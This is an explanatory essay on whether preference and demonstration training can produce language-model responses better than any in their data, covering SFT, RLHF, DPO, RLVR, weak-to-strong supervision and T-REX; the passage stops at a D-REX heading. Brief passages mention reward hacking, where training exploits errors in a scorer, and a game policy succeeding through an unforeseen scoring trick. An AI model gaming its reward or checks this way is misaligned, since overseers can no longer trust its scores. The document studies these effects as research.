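# Can learning from preferences or demonstrations find a better response than any in its data?

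## What the question asks and which methods it compares

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems well, which is called post-training. The people who supply the material for post-training can show the model only responses that someone is able to write, and can judge only responses that they have in front of them. Whether the trained model can produce a better response than any in that material is an open question, and the answer differs between training methods.

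A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the complete text the model returns. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. A reward is a number that represents a response's quality. The true reward is the quality people actually want, which in most tasks nobody can write down as a formula. Post-training tries to move probability towards responses with a high true reward, and its methods differ in what evidence they use about that reward.

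### Training signals and methods

The evidence comes in three forms. A demonstration is a response for the model to copy. A comparison is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. A score is a number attached to a response, which can be one the model has just written. Demonstrations require people to write good responses, comparisons require them to recognise the better of two, and scores require them to set up something that can do the scoring. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

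Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations by raising the probability of each successive token in the demonstrated response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to write demonstrations and used SFT to train OpenAI's model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. A demonstration contains no information about how good it is, or about which other responses would be worse. Copying indiscriminately can therefore reproduce mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a model to assert in half of its answers on the subject. Skilled programming, by contrast, may be rare in the text a model learns from, so a model that copies indiscriminately would rarely produce it.

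Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores derived from human comparisons of responses. In the version of Ouyang and colleagues, labellers ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, which predicts a reward for any response. The language model then wrote responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF differs from SFT in adjusting the model at the level of the whole response and in supplying negative examples as well as positive ones.

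Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model from which training began. In its standard form, the pairs are fixed before training and the model generates no responses during it. Any increase in the probability of a response outside the pairs must therefore be a side effect of changing the probabilities of responses in them.

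Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known final answer to a mathematics problem or a suite of tests for a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero whose reward was the equally weighted sum of two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. R1-Zero skipped SFT, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, so its training at this stage used no worked solutions, though it still required known answers or a way to test them.

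An automatic check still only approximates the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models two kinds of mistake: rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. Formatting alone can cause a check to reject a correct answer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, extracting the final answer from a response more flexibly sometimes raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. That was in evaluation, but a check used for training can misread a response in the same way. DeepSeek nevertheless preferred rules to a learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that learned ones are open to reward hacking, where training finds responses that score well by exploiting errors in the scorer.

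### Four responses and three targets

A small artificial example helps explain what "better than the data" could mean. A prompt has exactly four possible responses, each with two measurable features, such as thoroughness and clarity. The true reward is the first feature plus twice the second.

| Response | Features | True reward | Reference probability | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
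| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.3 | yes |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.199 | yes |
| D | (2, 1.5) | 5 | 0.001 | no |

The least demanding target is to beat the data's average reward. If the data contain A, B and C equally often, that average is 2. A policy that writes B half the time and C half the time earns 2.5, so it meets the target without producing a new response. Always writing C earns 3, the most a policy can earn by only selecting among the responses in the data.

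To beat the best response in the data for this prompt, the policy must average a reward above 3, which requires writing D. An even harder target is the best response available, meaning the best that could be written at all, whether or not it is in the data. D meets both targets in the example only because there are just four possible responses. If there were a fifth with a reward of 9, a policy that always wrote D would beat every response in the data but still fall well short of the best available.

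When a task is judged only on whether the result is correct, all correct responses are equally good. If the data already contain a correct response to a given problem, no response can be better, and if they contain none, a single correct response meets all three targets. The quality of an essay or a piece of advice has no such limit, so a response that is better than the examples may still be far from the best possible.

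Published results often measure something else. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the largest trained model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. That is a large improvement over the starting point, but it does not show whether the outputs were better than the contractors' average or best demonstrations.

### From preferences to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

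Comparisons have to be converted into rewards somehow, and most work on preference training does it with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward r and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. In the example, a labeller prefers C to A with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and C to B with probability σ(1), about 0.73. This noise in the labels is useful because how often labels disagree indicates how far apart two responses are in reward. Fitting a reward model means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

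The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 101, 102 and 103 for A, B and C would fit exactly as well as 1, 2 and 3. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless, because rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy. The formula also assumes that a single number for each response underlies people's choices. If labellers tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce those preferences. The rewards also reflect the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

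Given a reward, the obvious aim would be to maximise it. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call the unconstrained maximum the ultimate goal, and explain why practitioners pursue a substitute. The reward model contains errors, and a policy free to go anywhere would find them. The substitute subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

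maximise: expected reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives step by step. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) − reward / β. The reward can then move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(reward / β) on the reference probability. Dividing by a constant Z, chosen for each prompt so that the adjusted probabilities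 add up to one, makes the whole expression a KL divergence between the policy and a new distribution, apart from a term that no choice of policy affects. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. Hence:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

So each response starts with its old probability as a weight, and the reward multiplies that weight. The figures below show the result for the four responses if the learner had access to the true reward.

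| Response | Reference model | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.176 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.518 | 0.062 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.936 |
| Average reward | 1.70 | 2.40 | 4.87 |

At β = 1 the policy's average reward is above the data's average of 2 but below C's reward of 3. Even with the true reward and perfect optimisation, the policy produces D less than once in fifty attempts, because the other responses start out much more likely. C starts out 199 times as likely as D, so D overtakes it only if exp(2/β) exceeds 199, which requires β below about 0.38. Lowering β does little harm when the reward is right. But when the reward is a guess about responses nobody has judged, the same multiplication at a low β can favour the response whose reward is most overestimated.

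### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Tajwar and colleagues observe that methods for learning from preferences all aim, in principle, at the same optimal policy, but that reaching it would take unlimited computation and data that fully cover the possible responses. Here the data lack D, so the details of a method matter. Three of these details vary independently, though a method's name tends to imply a particular combination of them.

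The methods differ in the form of the feedback, which can be a demonstration, a comparison or a score, and in whether the responses are fixed or fresh. Offline training uses responses that exist before training begins, while online training samples new ones from the current policy. People usually think of DPO as using comparisons on fixed responses and RLVR as using scores on fresh ones, but these pairings are only conventions. *Humanline* (2025) mentions existing proposals for online versions of offline methods and offline versions of online ones. GRPO is a score-based method that compares each response's score with the average of a group. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues ran it on responses that did not come from the current policy, and it performed as well as or significantly better than the usual version with fresh samples.

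*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest separation between the effect of fresh responses and the effect of using pairs or scores. Every run started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, an automatic check marked each answer correct or incorrect. GRPO received these results as scores, and DPO received them as pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. On the Math500 benchmark, the starting model solved 47.4% of problems. DPO reached 53.7% with pairs sampled once, before training, and 58.7% with fresh pairs at every step. GRPO reached 58.1%. Fresh pairs therefore added about five points, while the difference between pairs and scores was smaller than the standard error. The responses did not have to be completely fresh, since updating the model that wrote them only once every 100 training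 steps did just as well, at 58.9%.

On open-ended instructions, where a reward model scored the responses, the form of the feedback mattered more. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. Freshness again had the larger effect. All these results come from one small model, so they are stronger evidence that the two choices have separate effects than of how large each effect would be elsewhere.

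Offline training can use the starting model's own outputs, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in their offline run. In ordinary RLHF, the policy keeps generating fresh responses, but the reward model that scores them was fitted to comparisons people made earlier. Tajwar and colleagues stress this, and find it surprising that fresh sampling helps at all when online and offline methods draw on the same human data. Ouyang and colleagues describe the alternative, in which labellers compare outputs of the latest policy and the cycle of comparison and training repeats, though most of their comparisons came from the earlier supervised models.

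The remaining choice is whether the learner can apply what it learns about one response to another. A learner that keeps a separate entry for each of A, B, C and D can't, because labels on the first three never change its entry for D. A learner that uses the two features instead can estimate D from responses that share those features, though the estimate may be wrong. This choice doesn't depend on the form of the feedback or the freshness of the responses.

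Real language models resemble the learner with features far more than the one with separate entries, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in the fine-tuning data. Transfer can also hurt performance. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on open-ended chat prompts with the reward model, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Both results concern transfer between prompts, while D concerns only transfer between responses to the same prompt.

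### The puzzle of response D

D is better than any response in the data, and it differs from C only in having more of both features. Nobody has demonstrated it, compared it with anything or scored it. The reference model can write D but almost never does. In 100 sampled responses, the chance that D appears at least once is under 10%.

Zhao and colleagues use two terms that help explain how D differs from the rest. Reshaping is training that redistributes probability among responses above some small threshold, and expansion is training that raises a response above it. They ignore behaviour below the threshold because a language model gives nearly every text some probability, so knowing that a response is possible is uninformative. They define both terms for individual token choices, but the idea also applies to whole responses. With a threshold of 0.01, making C more common than A is reshaping,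 and making D common requires expansion.

Theory suggests how hard that could be. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) restates earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner, offline or online, needs a number of samples roughly equal to a measure of how thinly its starting model covers the best policy. For a policy that always writes D, the natural counterpart of that measure is 1 divided by D's starting probability of 0.001, or 1,000. The number could be far larger for a real task, where any one exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, so D more plausibly represents a kind of answer than a single text. But the worst case assumes the least helpful structure, and the four responses do have some structure, since A, B and C show different combinations of two features.

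The puzzle, then, is whether training that begins with A, B and C can turn D from a one-in-a-thousand accident into the usual response.

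## Copying demonstrations: when the copy does better than its sources

In the ideal case of unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, SFT produces a model that writes each response exactly as often as the demonstrators do. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which equals a constant set by the demonstrators plus the KL divergence between their distribution of responses and the model's. The cross-entropy is lowest when this divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are the same.

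Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove what this means for quality. If k demonstrators answer every prompt equally often, the ideal copy is an equal mixture of them, and its expected reward is the average of theirs:

reward of the copy = (reward of demonstrator 1 + … + reward of demonstrator k) / k

An average can't exceed its largest value, so some demonstrator does at least as well as the copy. In the four-response example, an ideal copy averages 2, the same as the data. It never writes D, because training pushes D's probability towards zero.

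This ceiling holds when the model draws responses at its learned probabilities, the demonstrators all answer the same prompts equally often, the fit is perfect, and no information enters except the demonstrations. A copy can do better than its best source only when at least one of these conditions fails.

### Cancelling scattered errors

The easiest condition to change is the temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks a response. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with its learned probability. The usual implementation raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one, so lowering τ favours the likelier options. As τ approaches zero, the model becomes nearly certain to pick the most probable option.

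Suppose demonstrators play the best of nine chess moves 60% of the time and each of the other eight 5% of the time. An ideal copy sampled at temperature 1 also plays the best move 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so about 95% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. The demonstrators don't have to favour the best move individually. If two demonstrators each play it 45% of the time and a blunder 55% of the time, but their blunders differ, an equal mixture of the two gives the best move 45% and each blunder 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, though the best move only needs more support than any other single move.

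They prove that the copy beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most probable response would beat the best demonstrator. They give two cases in which it would. In one, a single demonstrator answers perfectly except for errors drawn uniformly at random from all the options. In the other, each of several demonstrators answers perfectly on a separate set of prompts and uniformly at random elsewhere, and the test includes prompts from at least two of the sets. Both cases assume the most favourable pattern of errors, because uniformly random mistakes never make a wrong answer the most probable one.

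Real chess players don't err uniformly, so the same team tested the idea on games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on the text of game records, using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models weren't given the rules or a picture of the board, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

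At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.001, the model capped at 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but the gains were concentrated in a few positions. This fits the idea that voting mostly removes occasional blunders.

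The model trained on data capped at 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions that recurred often enough to measure, they found the least variety of moves in the data capped at 1500. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three datasets and mostly from positions near the start or end of a game.

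The two successful models beat every player in their data over whole games, but in any single position a vote can only pick a move that some player would make. Voting therefore beats the data's average and can equal the best response in the data for a given prompt, but it can't exceed it. The paper notes that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

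Voting also reinforces mistakes that demonstrators share. The reference model in the four-response example writes A half the time, more often than any other response. Near temperature zero, it would always write A and earn 1, which is worse than the 1.70 it earns at temperature 1.

Votes are also easier to count when responses are identical. Lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with short answers. But two people rarely write the same essay, so for long responses the votes are counted one token at a time, and the most common next token may not lead to the best essay.

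### Choosing between sources and combining them

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call error cancelling "skill denoising" and add two other ways a copy can beat every source. One, skill selection, works when demonstrators answer more often on subjects they understand. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If the specialist supplies 80% of the demonstrations in each field, an ideal copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even at temperature 1.

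For two demonstrators a and b, the paper proves that beating both requires

average over prompts of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where r is the reward a demonstrator earns on a prompt and g is the share of that prompt's demonstrations they supply. In other words, whoever answers a prompt more often must tend to be the one who answers it better. People who write most confidently about what they understand least would break the condition.

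To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. Simulated experts, each with a partly wrong version of the network, wrote paragraphs of facts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on these paragraphs. With 100 experts who each had a random 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of queries correctly when it always took its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. When experts instead knew particular topics and mostly wrote about those, accuracy approached 100% with enough experts, even though each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

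In both experiments, some expert had already written the correct answer to almost every query the model got right. Skill generalisation, by contrast, concerns prompts that no expert could answer. For example, a query might ask for a person's country of birth when one expert knows only the town and another knows only which country that town is in. The researchers tested this with a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which they trained on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On two-step queries that combined different experts' knowledge, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses based on which items often occur together.

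Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. According to the paper, this turns the task back into skill selection, because some expert has stated each step. A correct answer to one of these queries meets all three targets, since no expert could have given it. But without intermediate steps, the model answered correctly only about a third of the time, even though it recalled the single facts almost perfectly.

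A model can also combine demonstrations within a single response. Suppose three people each demonstrate a three-step solution to the same problem, and each makes a mistake at a different step. At each step, two of the three are still right, so a model that wrote the majority's version of every step would produce a solution with no mistakes, which is better than any in the data.

Low temperature alone doesn't achieve this, because a language model chooses each step based on the text so far. After two correct steps, the only demonstration that matches exactly is the one that goes wrong at step three. To continue correctly, the model must also draw on the other two demonstrations, even though their earlier steps differ. A learner that keeps a separate entry for every text can't do this. The chess models must have similarly drawn on games with different earlier moves, since games rarely repeat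 each other beyond about the fifteenth move.

In the four-response example, C is as thorough as A and as clear as B. If the data contained only A and B, a model could combine their strengths to write C, which is better than both. Combining their strengths could not produce D, because D is more thorough and clearer than either demonstration.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A copy can also beat a single source if it fails to learn that source's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. Most tasks involved choosing between two labels, so a demonstration was a label rather than a long response.

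They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term encouraged the student to stay confident in its own predictions even where the labels contradicted them. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. They were also worse on reward modelling for ChatGPT,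 where the PGR was usually about 0.1.

These gains are compatible with the imitation ceiling. Burns and colleagues note that simple training on infinite data would reproduce the weak model's labels perfectly, including the mistakes, so the PGR would be zero. They attribute the gains to pretraining, which has already given the student useful representations of the task, so the weak labels only need to bring out what it can already do. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the errors.

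Later theoretical work describes the role of imperfect fitting more precisely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression and finds that the student beats its teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples lies in an intermediate range. With too few examples, the student has too little to learn from, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks and derives conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, which is a large improvement when errors are small. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

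*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) links these gains to errors cancelling out. It separates a teacher's error into variance, which comes from chance features of its training sample, and bias, which is systematic. When variance dominates, a student can always improve faster than its teacher as the amount of data grows. A student can also reduce bias, but only under narrower conditions.

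Experiments since 2023 have produced both much higher and much lower recovery. In image classification, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student grew. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used small open models as teacher and student on a task of predicting chat preferences. They spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. AI agents that devised and tested their own methods reached 0.97. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and receive scores based on the correct labels, so their search used information from those labels as well as the weak ones.

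The agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. High recovery on small models is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

When a weak label is wrong and the student's answer is right, the student has beaten the only response in its fine-tuning data for that example. It may not have beaten everything in its pretraining data, though. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text contains human-level performance, which may make the student's abilities artificially easy to bring out. Even with a PGR of 1, the student would only match the same model trained on correct labels, and that model's performance can fall well short of the best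 available.

### Adding assumptions about the reward

None of these methods reaches D, because none gives the learner a reason to prefer more thoroughness or clarity than the demonstrations contain. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) provides such a reason by assumption. Apprenticeship learning means learning to act by watching an expert when the reward is unknown. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and searched for a policy whose average features match the expert's. Matching these averages guarantees a matching reward whatever the weights are, so the apprentice earns about the same reward as the expert, even when the expert performs badly.

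Syed and Schapire additionally assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it never lowers the reward. They then set up a game. The apprentice picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the policy look worst relative to the expert. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The value of the game is

v* = max over policies, min over weights, of weights · (policy's average features − expert's average features)

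This value is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy does at least as well as the expert. If some policy has more of every feature than the expert, v* is positive and that policy beats the expert whatever the true weights are. To approximate v*, the algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. It repeats these steps many times and returns a random mixture of the policies it found. With enough demonstrations and repetitions, the mixture's value is very likely to be at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error.

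Suppose the expert always writes C, and D scores 1 higher on thoroughness and 0.5 higher on clarity. The opponent puts all the weight on clarity, where D's lead is smaller, so v* is 0.5. The learner therefore chooses D, which beats the best response in the data, even though the learner doesn't know that clarity counts double.

The learner won't necessarily find the best response available. If there were a fifth response with features (0, 4.5), its true reward would be 9, but the learner would write it only 10% of the time and D the other 90%. A policy that wrote it more often would do worse against an opponent who put all the weight on thoroughness. The learner gives up the highest reward under the true weighting to protect itself against every possible weighting.

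Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator, with features that favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, having 1.1 collisions per second. The apprentice drove just as fast but had only 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The apprentice that observed it drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. An apprentice with no expert achieved the same result, so in that case the improvement came entirely from the features and their signs.

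The assumption is much harder to justify for text. More detail improves a thin answer but can ruin a long one, so the sign of its effect isn't fixed. A designer who is unsure can include both a feature and its negative, but Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert. The method also requires predicting the features of undemonstrated policies and searching among them. A ranking of the demonstrations could supply the missing signs, since it contains evidence about which features make one response better than another.

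## What comparisons reveal about responses nobody compared

In the four-response example, labellers prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. A learner that sees only these rates can work backwards through the Bradley–Terry formula to the differences in reward:

difference in reward = log(share preferring the first / share preferring the second)

The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, and the logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2. So B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1 and C beats A by 2.

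A learner that stores a separate reward for each response can learn nothing more from these labels. Their probability doesn't depend on D's reward, so a reward of −100 for D fits them as well as a reward of 100.

### From separate entries to shared features

Suppose the learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of thoroughness and clarity. C and B differ only by one unit of thoroughness, so thoroughness has a weight of 1. C and A differ only by one unit of clarity, so clarity has a weight of 2. D has features (2, 1.5), so its predicted reward is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so strictly the learner predicts that D's reward is 2 higher than C's and that labellers would prefer D to C 88% of the time.

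Reward models for language also rely on shared features, but the network learns these instead of a designer naming them. Lambert describes the model as computing its score from one internal representation of the whole response, often the one at the final token. Because labellers compare only a small number of prompt–response pairs with one another, Sun and Shen (2024) rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, for their analysis in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. A new response's score depends on its embedding, even if no label involves that response.

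Disagreements among labellers reveal the sizes of the weights. If everyone always chose the better response, the labels would show only that both weights are positive and that clarity's is larger. That is enough to rank D above C, because D has more of both features, but it may not be enough when one response has more clarity and the other more thoroughness. For example, a response with features (0, 1.6) has a true reward of 3.2, slightly above C's. But weights of 1 for thoroughness and 1.1 for clarity fit the same labels and give that response 1.76, below C's 2.1.

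Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for tasks with many steps. Noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones, as long as the noise follows the assumed formula exactly and the data are unlimited.

### When the trend stops

Suppose instead that thoroughness helps only up to one unit, and that every unit beyond that costs 5:

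true reward = thoroughness + 2 × clarity − 5 × (thoroughness above 1)

A, B and C have at most one unit of thoroughness, so their rewards and the preference rates stay the same. D's reward is now 0, lower than that of any response in the data. The learner still finds weights of 1 and 2, and still predicts a reward of 5 for D. A policy trained on that prediction at β = 0.25 would write D about 94% of the time and get an average reward of about 0.19, compared with 1.70 for the reference model.

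Labels on A, B and C can't distinguish the two cases, however many there are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited, exhaustive comparisons contain enough information to recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons that leave out D aren't exhaustive, and the omission matters here because the best response is D in one case and C in the other.

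Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that when a new environment leads to very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others. In the example, that bias is the assumption that each feature always adds the same amount.

The fitted reward correctly predicts how good a new response is only if the trend among the compared responses continues as far as the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation. The fitted reward represents whatever the labellers were judging in the responses they saw.

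### T-REX: learning from ranked failures

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such trends continue in practice, using simulated robots and video games. Its method, T-REX, starts from a set of poor attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. Each complete attempt corresponds to a response.

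A neural network gives each moment of an attempt a reward, and these rewards are summed to give the attempt's total. Training adjusts the network with the Bradley–Terry formula so that higher-ranked attempts get larger totals. A dozen attempts yield few pairs, so T-REX mostly compares thousands of short clips cut from them, and each clip gets the rank of its attempt. This adds noise, since a good attempt can include bad moments. PPO then trains a policy on the fitted reward by trial and error, so the policy can try behaviour that no demonstration contains.

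The robots had to run forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations came from an agent at early stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by true reward. The table gives the distance travelled. Its last column shows the result for an agent trained directly on the true reward, which is roughly the best result available.

| Robot | Demonstrations used | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on true reward |
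|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings and came close to the best available in two of them, both on Hopper. With the worst nine demonstrations, HalfCheetah crawled much as it did in the demonstrations, but faster. The robots also received the simulator's standard penalty for effort, but that penalty alone didn't make them move forward.

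Brown and colleagues also checked the fitted reward on attempts far better than any in its training data. Its predictions followed the true reward closely for HalfCheetah and Hopper but less closely for Ant, and they attribute the failure on Ant to this weaker match.

T-REX used 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games, which a person could rank with at most 66 comparisons per game. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen.

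| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX again won in seven of eight cases. These scores somewhat overstate how well it would do in practice, because each comes from the best of three training runs, and someone without the true score couldn't tell which run was best.

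The largest gain, on Q*bert, is the least informative about extrapolation. The fitted reward predicted the quality of better attempts poorly, and the policy succeeded because it found a repeatable way to score that no demonstration had shown, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. On Pong, the fitted reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

Trained on demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best novice on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. On Video Pinball, it scored about 20,000 against the novice's 4,210. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and less than half the best novice's score on Ms Pacman. Both of these games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

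In another test, online workers ranked the original demonstrations by watching pairs of videos. Their majority labels matched the true order in only 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. On Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero.

### D-REX: making the ranking automatically

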